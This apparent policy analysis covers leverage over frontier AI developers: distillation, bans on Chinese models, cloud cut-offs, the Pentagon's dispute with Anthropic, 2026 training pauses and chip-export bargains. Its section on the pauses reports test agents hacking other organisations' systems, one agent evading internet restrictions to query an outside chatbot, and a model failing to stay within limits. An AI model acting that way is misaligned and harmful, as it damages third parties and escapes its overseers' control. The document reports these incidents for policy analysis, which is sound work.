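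Developers forbid customers from copying their models through distillation and close the accounts of those they catch. Chinese companies have responded with fake accounts and proxy networks, according to the House committees. The House Homeland Security Committee noted that in July 2026 the White House's science adviser said Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, may have run a covert platform for this purpose. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes a method in which copiers buy logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. This is harder to stop because closing the copier's own account doesn't cut off access to the logs.

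In October Anthropic stopped letting users edit the earlier part of a conversation, because such edits had helped copiers extract Claude's reasoning, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). If distillation explains much of China's progress, the country's lag should now grow. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) cites a November CNBC report that anti-distillation measures and tighter chip controls could together widen the gap through 2027. But the new chip rule came only weeks after Anthropic's change, so it will be difficult to tell which one caused any widening.

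### American proposals against copying and Chinese models

Congress has several proposals against distillation. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, drafted in April 2026, would have the government identify Chinese and Russian companies that copy American models and consider sanctions on them. A bipartisan bill from October would have NIST write guidance on defending against copying. One of its sponsors says in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. As of mid-October, the government had not blacklisted anyone for distillation.

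China rejects the accusations and has promised "countermeasures" if Washington uses them to hold back Chinese industry. Critics accuse American developers of hypocrisy, because they trained their models on pirated books and other people's web pages. American companies learn from Chinese models too. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. The hypocrisy charge is fair but has little bearing on whether copying shortens the lag.

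The proposals on Chinese open-weight models aim instead to stop Americans from depending on them. An order made public in October bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies. In November the two House committees proposed banning all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The committees compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later paid billions of dollars to replace.

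American companies have strong reasons to use these models. Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per unit of text. In August, 60 per cent of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Uren calls the committees "a bit handwavy" about the security risks, since any AI system could have flaws that ordinary tests miss. DoorDash, which the committees investigated, already treats everything its models produce as untrusted.

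The comparison with Huawei is weaker in one respect, because China can't recall a model that an American company has already downloaded. It could withhold later versions, and users would gradually fall behind. Hidden behaviour trained into a model is a more serious worry for a power grid or a government network, so limits on those uses are easier to defend than a general ban.

Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Chinese developers fear a general ban. Nvidia opposes one and has an obvious interest in doing so, since companies that run Chinese models in the United States still need chips. Making downloads illegal would discourage law-abiding companies but do little to deter someone already planning a serious crime.

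Political pressure has had some effect without a ban. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor, which built its Composer 2 coding model on Kimi K2.5, told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". The customer's own government exerted this leverage, and the Chinese supplier had no say in it.

The committees also want a national programme to build American open-weight models, with public computing power and lawful access to frontier models for training. Uren considers this their best idea, because companies will keep choosing Chinese models until they have a good alternative. The programme would probably reduce American dependence on China more than a ban would. But Chinese companies could also download the American models, and the US government could not take them back.

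## Who can make a frontier AI developer stop

There is no public record of a supplier halting a training run at a leading American AI developer. Several suppliers could make such a run very difficult, but the companies that supply OpenAI and Anthropic with chips, data centres and money also earn a great deal from them. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to take two models offline within hours. When OpenAI paused some of its training that summer, it presented this as its own decision.

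### What each supplier could withhold

| Supplier | What it could withhold | How soon it would hurt | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designers such as Nvidia | New chips | Months, because installed chips keep working | Chips from AMD, Google or Amazon, or the developer's own design |
| TSMC | Manufacture of nearly all those chips | Months | Samsung and Intel, which could not soon replace most of its output |
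| Cloud companies | Chips that are already running | Minutes to days | Other clouds, or the developer's own data centres |
| Investors | The next round of funding | Months, depending on cash in hand | Other investors, a stock market listing, revenue |
| US government | Contracts, export permission, legal permission to operate | Hours to months | Other customers for the contracts, but nothing for the legal permission |

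Nvidia has less leverage over Anthropic than over most developers, because Anthropic also trains its models on Google's and Amazon's chips. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is hiring a team to design its own chips. These alternatives don't protect Anthropic from TSMC's leverage, because TSMC manufactures nearly all of them.

Investors have less control than their stakes suggest. Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic but have no seats on its board, and a nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors. Investors can still refuse to put in more money, which matters most to OpenAI because it has promised to spend far more on computing power than it has ever earned.

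The clearest example of a supplier and investor putting pressure on a developer came in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to him and to any employee who followed. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. A board that tried to stop a training run might face the same threat, although OpenAI's board had not been trying to do that.

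### Suppliers that depend on the developers

Under an October 2025 agreement, Microsoft holds about 27 per cent of OpenAI, a stake it then valued at about $135 billion. OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's other cloud orders. Within a week, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. It had already agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle, according to press reports.

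In January 2026 Microsoft told investors that about 45 per cent of its $625 billion backlog of commercial contracts came from OpenAI. Microsoft could badly damage OpenAI by cutting it off, but doing so would put much of that backlog at risk. If the cut-off also reduced OpenAI's value by a fifth, Microsoft would lose about $27 billion on its OpenAI shares.

Anthropic has similar ties. In November 2025 Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in it and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, which uses Nvidia's chips. Amazon had by then invested $8 billion, and Google had agreed to supply up to a million of its own chips. The companies have since revised or enlarged several of these deals, so the figures show the pattern of investment and supply more reliably than the current totals.

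SpaceX, which owns xAI, is both a supplier to Anthropic and a direct competitor. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) cites a CNBC report that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX might gain from slowing Anthropic down, but if it stopped supplying Anthropic, it would lose $15 billion a year in payments.

In terms of the earlier model, *L* is very large for a frontier AI developer, because it can't train anything without computing power. The weak point is *p*, the chance that the supplier would punish the developer. A cloud company that profits from a training run has little reason to stop it, and if the company did, a competitor could take over the orders, as with the two sellers of a reprocessing plant.

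### How a cloud cut-off might go

In 2024 Sastry and colleagues suggested that governments could require cloud companies to report large training runs. They also discussed multiparty control, in which a risky run could go ahead only if several parties agreed to release the computing power for it. They offered these as illustrations and disagreed among themselves about which would be desirable.

Suppose a rule forbids training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations without permission, and a developer secretly starts one on 100,000 rented B200 chips. If the chips work at 40 per cent of their top speed, the run will exceed the limit in about 13 days.

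The cloud company has to notice the training run before it can stop it. It knows how many chips the customer has rented, how much power they draw and how much data they exchange, but it usually can't see what they are calculating. A traditional training run is fairly easy to recognise because thousands of chips constantly exchange updates. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding, is harder to spot because the chips spend much of their time generating answers, as they would when serving ordinary customers. To detect it, the cloud company would probably have to rely on the developer's declaration or a whistleblower.

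The cloud provider then needs a legal reason to act. Standard cloud contracts typically let the provider suspend a customer that breaks the law or endangers the provider's systems. The largest developers negotiate their own terms, most of which are secret. If the training run broke a law, the provider would have good grounds to suspend it. If the run were dangerous but legal, a provider that suspended it could be breaching the contract, and the developer could sue.

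A contract may also give the customer time to fix a breach, often about 30 days. In this example, the run would exceed the limit before that period ended. A government order or a clause allowing immediate suspension could shorten the wait.

Moving the model elsewhere is quick. A model with two trillion weights, plus the working data needed to resume training, might take up 30 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit connection could copy in 40 minutes. Finding another 100,000 chips is harder. A developer with spare capacity at a second cloud could restart within days by postponing other work, but one that needed new capacity might wait months and might also have to rewrite software for a different kind of chip.

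A developer that rents equally from four cloud providers would lose a quarter of its computing power if one cut it off. That would set it back about as far as losing its rented chips would set back China. To stop the developer completely, all four providers would have to refuse together, and they would need a law compelling them to do so or protecting them from a competition lawsuit.

This kind of control has become harder in some ways since Sastry and colleagues wrote. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The big developers now spread their work over more cloud providers and are building their own data centres. The chip rule of November 2026 requires data centres to check their customers for links to China and other restricted countries, but this gives them no reason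 to question an American developer.

### The order of June 2026

The government can act much faster than a cloud company. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the company announced the same day that it was disabling both models. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic complied, but objected that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments."

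Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and cloud suppliers, seems to have helped trigger the order. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* relays a Semafor report, based on an unnamed person close to the White House, that Amazon told the government about the flaw in Fable's safeguards. If so, Amazon influenced its customer without withholding anything. Anthropic kept using Amazon's cloud and later worked with Amazon to review the flaw.

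According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company tightened its safeguards, offered officials earlier access to new models, and promised government testers a significant amount of computing power. The order had made no direct demand about training, but it had barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the two models. Many researchers at American developers are not citizens, so a similar order on an unreleased model could seriously disrupt training at any of these companies.

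### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In their dispute, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to remove limits from its models. According to the company's court filing, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and that September it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". The company says it dropped all its restrictions except bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

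Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted those two removed as well. On 24 February 2026 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree, and Amodei refused two days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the Pentagon ordered staff to remove it within 180 days. President Trump had also told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology (CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*).

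The direct loss to Anthropic was small. Its Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, and in February the company had put its annual revenue at $14 billion, based on current sales. Even if paid in full in one year, the contract would have been less than 2 per cent of revenue. Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified network, so the government had a substitute.

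On 27 February Hegseth declared publicly that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia supply Anthropic and also sell to the military, so he was in effect ordering them to choose between the two. If they had dropped Anthropic, it would have lost most of its computing power. The formal order was far narrower and covered only the Pentagon's own systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon.

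#### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had used two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. It won one case and lost the other.

| | Federal court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |
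| Effect | Permanent injunction against it | Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it |

The California judge found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. The appeals court decided that the exclusion followed from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with its public statements about AI safety, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The court also excused the Pentagon for skipping required steps before the designation, because it did not think those steps would have changed the result.

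ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic probably had "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant. They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would train Claude to refuse tasks the military needed. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read this law, like the other one, as requiring malicious intent.

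Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

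If the ruling stands, it will make safety limits more expensive for every developer that sells to the Pentagon. All of them train their models to refuse some requests, and under the majority's reasoning a refusal can be a supply-chain risk whatever the developer's motive. Anthropic kept its two bans, but a company that earned a larger share of its income from the military might not.

The government was also divided. In late June, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, the Commerce Department was letting some government entities use Mythos 5 again, according to CBS News. A developer in that position can hope that agencies that want its models will restrain those that want to punish it. This makes any single threat less believable, including one meant to make the company more careful.

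### Who decided on the pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by immediately pausing research-cluster work that let its frontier models run code or use tools with internet access. It later halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

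In a related decision on 7 August, OpenAI paused any work on Astra, the model it released in September, that did not meet stricter security requirements. It gave its own safety rules as the reason, since it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

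None of these posts mentions a demand from a supplier or the government. A White House official also told reporters that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The posts and the official's statement are good evidence that nobody gave a formal order, but weaker evidence against private pressure, which neither side would have much reason to publish.

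OpenAI has given slightly different accounts of its motives. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026)), and Altman said the decision was not about a single incident (eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*). But *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause after the incident to make training more secure. The break-in was probably the immediate cause, and Astra's test results made the problem more urgent.

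OpenAI's own Safety and Security Committee could also have ordered a stop. Under commitments the company made to Delaware's attorney general in 2025, the committee can halt the release of a model. OpenAI (2026) said in July that the committee was overseeing the review of the incident, but OpenAI's posts do not say that the committee used this power.

OpenAI says the pauses delayed its research, and that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it covers. A company that takes on such burdens alone may fall behind its competitors. Anthropic had cited a version of this problem in February, when it withdrew a promise to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them. It argued that if only the careful developers paused, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

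Anthropic nevertheless stopped some work that summer, after its own models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. In a post on 31 August, it said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI again stopped some of its work in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got round internet restrictions on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Those incidents would give the government a reason to complain, but neither report says the government ordered the pause.

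On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its limits. The evidence on who made this decision is weaker than for August, because it comes from press reports rather than OpenAI's own account. Those reports do not mention any supplier or official demanding it.

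The threat of government action may still have influenced these decisions. By August every developer had seen Anthropic lose two models for more than two weeks, and OpenAI may have preferred to pause on its own terms rather than be ordered to. As with nuclear sanctions, a threat that works this way leaves little evidence. But OpenAI also had good reason to stop anyway, because its agents had just attacked another company.

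### The White House accord of 29 September 2026

Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence the day after the Journal's report. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets out what the companies promised:

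- controls to monitor what their models can do, during training as well as after release, and to prevent them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team to check that those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems

The accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). It names no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard's *US AI accord*), so each company can choose its own. Its text says only that turning the steps into law "may make sense" over time. Basu (2026) sums up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as pressing ahead while the companies police themselves.

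A company that broke its promises could still face objections from customers and investors, and regulators could argue that it had deceived the public. An outside auditor's report would also give a worried board better grounds for stopping a training run, which may be the accord's most useful effect. But the published terms do not specify what test result should stop a run, or who could require a stop if the board did not.

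Suppliers have no role in enforcing the accord. Nvidia and Google, which sell chips or computing power to other developers, signed it, but its four steps concern how a company controls its own models. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing, as did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. If a developer failed its audit, its cloud providers could keep renting it chips without breaking the accord.

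## Trading chips and protection for limits on AI

Chipmakers and cloud companies have little reason to restrain the American developers that pay them, but the US government can attach conditions to chip exports. It has used those conditions mainly to get help against China. Some researchers want chips to go only to countries that accept limits on their own AI.

### How the Netherlands and Japan joined the tool controls

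In 2018 the Dutch government approved the export of EUV technology to China, and the United States pressed it to reconsider, as van der Lugt recounts in *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip* (2024). By 2019 the Dutch had stopped granting licences for EUV machines, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*.

The American rules of October 2022 stopped American companies from selling advanced tools to Chinese chip factories but left Dutch and Japanese companies free to develop replacements and take over the orders. CSIS thought China would probably need decades to replace the American tools by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The United States still acted alone at first, because Chinese companies were stocking up and it wanted to show its allies that it would bear the same costs it was asking them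 to bear.

NBC San Diego reported that Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council then raised the matter with Dutch officials. On 27 January 2023, after talks with national security officials in Washington, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to block some exports of their most advanced machines, as Swanson reported in *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China's Access* (2023). The governments did not announce the agreement, probably because they feared Chinese retaliation. CSIS's sources said it covered advanced lithography machines and included a promise not to fill orders that American companies had to refuse.

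Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September, according to Asia Financial's *Dutch Restrict Chip Exports Amid US Push to Tighten China Curbs*. The Dutch rules covered ASML's best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before EUV.

Washington wanted further restrictions, and in October 2023 it began to restrict two older DUV models itself, on the grounds that they contained some American parts. Members of the Dutch parliament asked what this meant for their country's sovereignty, and ASML struggled to get licences from two governments. In September 2024 the Netherlands regained control of licensing for both models by adopting the policy Washington had already imposed. It copied the relevant American wording into its own rules, as tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova* reports, citing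 Reuters.

### Whether defence ties mattered

The Netherlands and Japan both rely on American protection, and the officials who negotiated with them worked on national security. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, attributes the allies' cooperation to a shared concern about China and to "alliance politics". But no threat to withdraw American protection is publicly known. The documented pressure concerned the parts that Dutch and Japanese toolmakers need from American suppliers. ASML itself makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego.

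The alliance may have mattered even without any threat. A government that sees the United States as its protector is more likely to share its view of China, and the Dutch trade minister said in 2023 that she was acting for her own country's security. This is hard to test because there is no country with a leading toolmaker outside the American alliances to use as a comparison.

A dispute in January 2026 gives a little more evidence. President Trump threatened tariffs on the Netherlands and seven other European countries over Greenland, a territory of Denmark, a NATO ally. He soon backed down, and the Dutch chip controls stayed in place. The United States depends on ASML for this policy as much as ASML depends on American parts, and *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future*, a commentary from Bond University, points out that the Dutch could have gained leverage over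 Washington merely by hinting that their cooperation was conditional.

Congress is considering another threat over technology. The MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking tools. If they refused, Washington would extend its foreign direct product rule to their companies' exports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The bill mainly targets maintenance. American toolmakers may not service advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains.

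By mid-November the Dutch government had rejected the bill's reach into its territory as "unacceptable", according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). ASML earned a third of its 2025 revenue in China, and its finance chief said a full ban on servicing could cut total revenue by 14 to 15 per cent. Two Chinese memory makers have already stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales would not affect them for a while. But without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories would start to produce more faulty chips within 12 to 18 months.

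### What the Gulf states agreed to

The Gulf states want American weapons and protection as well as chips. That gives Washington more to bargain with than it has in Europe, where its allies make much of the equipment it wants to control.

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser, used to work with Huawei and owned stakes in Chinese companies. After American officials objected, G42 said it would remove Huawei's equipment and sell the stakes. In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, under security assurances that the two companies had worked out with the American and Emirati governments. This may be the clearest case so far of access to American chips changing how a foreign company behaves, though outsiders cannot verify much of it because the detailed terms are secret. The published conditions did not bar G42 from training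 its own models, and it continued to do so.

In May 2025 Trump and the Emirati president announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw 5 gigawatts, about as much power as five large reactors produce. G42 would build it, and American companies would run most of it. According to press reports, a preliminary plan would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. The UAE also promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as its own.

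The first direct licences were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for G42, on condition that the company met security and reporting requirements. That many GB300s would still provide more computing power than 80,000 H100s, well above the three-year cap that the diffusion rule would have set for most countries.

In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into the group of countries that gets the most favourable treatment under American export rules. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* lists the official reasons: the UAE is a "Major Defense Partner" of the United States, supports American security interests and has promised to protect sensitive technology. That status brings military cooperation but no American promise to defend the country. The upgrade is the best public evidence that defence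 ties help a country get chips. However, it is a reward, and does not show that the UAE would lose American protection if it misused the chips.

Only companies that BIS has approved by name can receive AI chips in the UAE on the easier terms, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* describes the chips as effectively licence-free for approved users. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) corrects press reports that had applied that description to controlled goods in general. The Federal Register notice gives similar treatment to the UAE government and approved companies for some other sensitive goods. Because BIS approves companies one at a time, it can punish one without punishing the whole country. This makes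 the punishment easier to carry out, which raises *p* in the earlier model.

Saudi Arabia got its package on 18 November 2025, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited the White House. The two governments signed a defence agreement and an AI partnership, and declared they had finished negotiating the nuclear agreement that later left open a path to Saudi enrichment. Trump also approved a future sale of F-35 fighters and named Saudi Arabia a major non-NATO ally, which gives it easier access to American arms but no guarantee of defence. The crown prince raised the investment he had promised in the United States from $600 billion to nearly $1 trillion. The next day the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain, the kingdom's state-owned AI company, on the same terms as for G42.

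| Condition | Who accepted it | What it restrains |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Huawei equipment and sell Chinese investments | G42 | Diversion to China and Chinese influence over the company |
| Security and reporting rules for imported chips | G42 and Humain | Diversion to China |
| American companies run most of the campus | UAE | Diversion, and indirectly how much computing power Emirati companies control |
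| Approval of each company that receives chips | UAE | Diversion |
| Investment in the United States | UAE and Saudi Arabia | Neither, because it is a form of payment |
| American consent before enriching uranium covered by the nuclear agreement | Saudi Arabia | The partner's own capability |

None of the known AI conditions directly restricts what a Gulf company may build. The UAE has made no promise about AI comparable to its renunciation of enrichment. The closest condition is the reported limit on G42's share of chips, which would have given G42 about 100,000 a year and American companies 400,000. That might slow an Emirati developer, but G42 could use its share to train whatever it liked.

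Combining defence, AI and nuclear deals increases what Saudi Arabia could lose by breaking any one of them. It also gives the United States more reasons to overlook a breach, as it overlooked Pakistan's nuclear programme when it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. An American president would have to risk arms sales and a large investment pledge to punish the Saudi AI company Humain for renting chips to a prohibited customer.

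### Has a guarantor threatened an ally over AI?

No guarantor is publicly known to have threatened an ally's protection over the ally's own AI programme. Such threats could have been made privately, since historians learned of the warnings to West Germany only from declassified records. But Washington has had little reason to threaten allies over AI. It has not asked Britain, France, Japan or South Korea to stop developing it, and the current administration wants allies to buy more American AI.

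The United States would also have less reason to withdraw troops over an ally's AI than over an ally's bomb. A West German bomb would have reduced the need for American protection and could have drawn the United States into a nuclear war. A strong French AI company may be an unwelcome competitor, but it does neither. The case for withdrawing troops could become stronger if an ally began to build an AI system that Washington considered dangerous to everyone.

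### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty's restrictions on nuclear exports. Its members would not export large quantities of the best AI chips to a country unless that country regulated its own frontier AI to an international standard. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would help write the standard and check which countries met it.

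A country that joined would get chips. In return, it would have to make its developers assess the risks of very large training runs beforehand, guard their model weights, report on their data centres and let outsiders test their models. The exporting countries would get some assurance that nobody was training a dangerous model in a "compute haven", where lax rules would also give local companies an unfair advantage. Belfield thinks that only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to participate actively, because they control the supply. The rules would not affect ordinary electronics, since they would cover only about one in 400,000 chips.

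Inspections would begin with a registry. Each chip would have a unique number, and sellers would report every transfer. Belfield believes that reports from just six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start the registry. If a chip went missing, its last recorded holder would be responsible. Auditors would only need to check a random sample, because a frontier training run needs so many chips that the sample should reveal a large theft.

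Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has a million registered chips and someone has secretly moved 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent. An auditor who checks 300 chips at random has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of discovering that at least one is missing. If only 750 chips are missing, roughly the number that triggers the American rule of November 2026, that chance falls to 20 per cent, and the auditor would need to check about 4,000 chips to restore it to 95 per cent. Sampling therefore protects well against secret frontier training but poorly against small leaks. It also works only if the registry is complete and the holder can't show the auditor a fake.

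Counting chips does not show how people use them, so Belfield suggests anonymous usage reports and a test in which an auditor sends a challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared training run may fail to answer in time. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is calculating.

If a country broke the rules, the others would stop selling it the best chips until it complied. Belfield also considers expiring hardware licences, which would affect chips already delivered.

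This threat could be stronger than a threat to withhold reactor fuel, because a country that loses its chips also loses the means to continue the forbidden programme. Suppose the left side of the earlier formula is 70 for a country, with *p* at 0.8, *a* at 0.9 and *L* at 100. If the programme has an even chance of success and would be worth 200, *qV* is 100, which exceeds 70, so the country carries on. If a cut-off would reduce the chance of success to 10 per cent, the overall chance becomes 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 18 per cent. *qV* then falls to 36, which is below 70, so the country stops. But if the country already has enough chips to finish, *qV* stays at 100 despite the cut-off.

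Belfield expects all this to take years or decades. The IAEA agreed its standard inspection rules only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. His plan, published in September 2024, was also meant to build on national rules such as President Biden's reporting order, which Trump has since revoked. The United States would now be asking other governments for stricter rules than it applies at home.

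### Atoms for Peace as a model

Several proposals for AI draw on "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's speech to the United Nations in December 1953. He offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology, under international oversight meant to keep them from using it for weapons. In *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, Hatz describes the offer as a "grand bargain" that also served American interests in the Cold War. The bargain helped create the IAEA, but it sped up the spread of nuclear weapons in some places, as India's use of its Canadian reactor showed.

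In an AI version of the bargain, a country would promise not to build or use dangerous systems in return for chips, models or expertise. Inspectors or testers would check that the country kept its promise, and the supplier would end the assistance if it did not. Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 essay *Chips for Peace*, which Hatz cites, proposes that the United States and its allies regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits and prevent non-members from undercutting them.

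The Eisenhower approach differs from Belfield's agreement mainly in emphasis, starting with what suppliers can give rather than what they can refuse. Both need the same inspections. Giving more raises *L*, but as the Indian case shows, it can also raise *q*, the recipient's chance of success. A country that receives thousands of chips and help in using them could become much better at AI before it breaks its promise.

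The bargain also requires the leading country to restrain itself a little. Hatz doubts that a government or company in a tight race can credibly promise to put safety first. A partner might reasonably suspect the United States of using safety to protect its lead.

### No "weapons-grade" AI

Hatz points out that AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade uranium, so a supplier would struggle to say what the other country must not build. A model that finds flaws in software helps both a bank defending itself and a criminal attacking it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, while the value of AI increases gradually as models improve.

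Belfield proposes using computing power as a stand-in for danger, because regulators often learn what a model can do only after training. He starts from the common threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which is easy to measure but includes harmless large models and misses dangerous small ones.

Hatz prefers "if-then commitments", under which developers could continue their work unless tests showed that a model had reached a dangerous capability agreed beforehand. They would then have to stop or add safeguards. This addresses the worry about dangerous capabilities more directly than counting operations does. But it depends on the quality of the tests and on developers keeping their promises when the tests find such a capability. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause gives reason to doubt that they would.

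For now, the most workable approach seems to be using computing power to identify which training runs deserve attention and capability tests to decide what happens next. A government that wanted to avoid punishment could still easily dispute the test results.

### Scarce chips and falling compute needs

*AI Frontiers* argues that a group of suppliers can control a technology only if it can deny others an essential ingredient, and that AI has no ingredient like plutonium or enriched uranium. It cites chip smuggling and the chance that Chinese companies will catch up.

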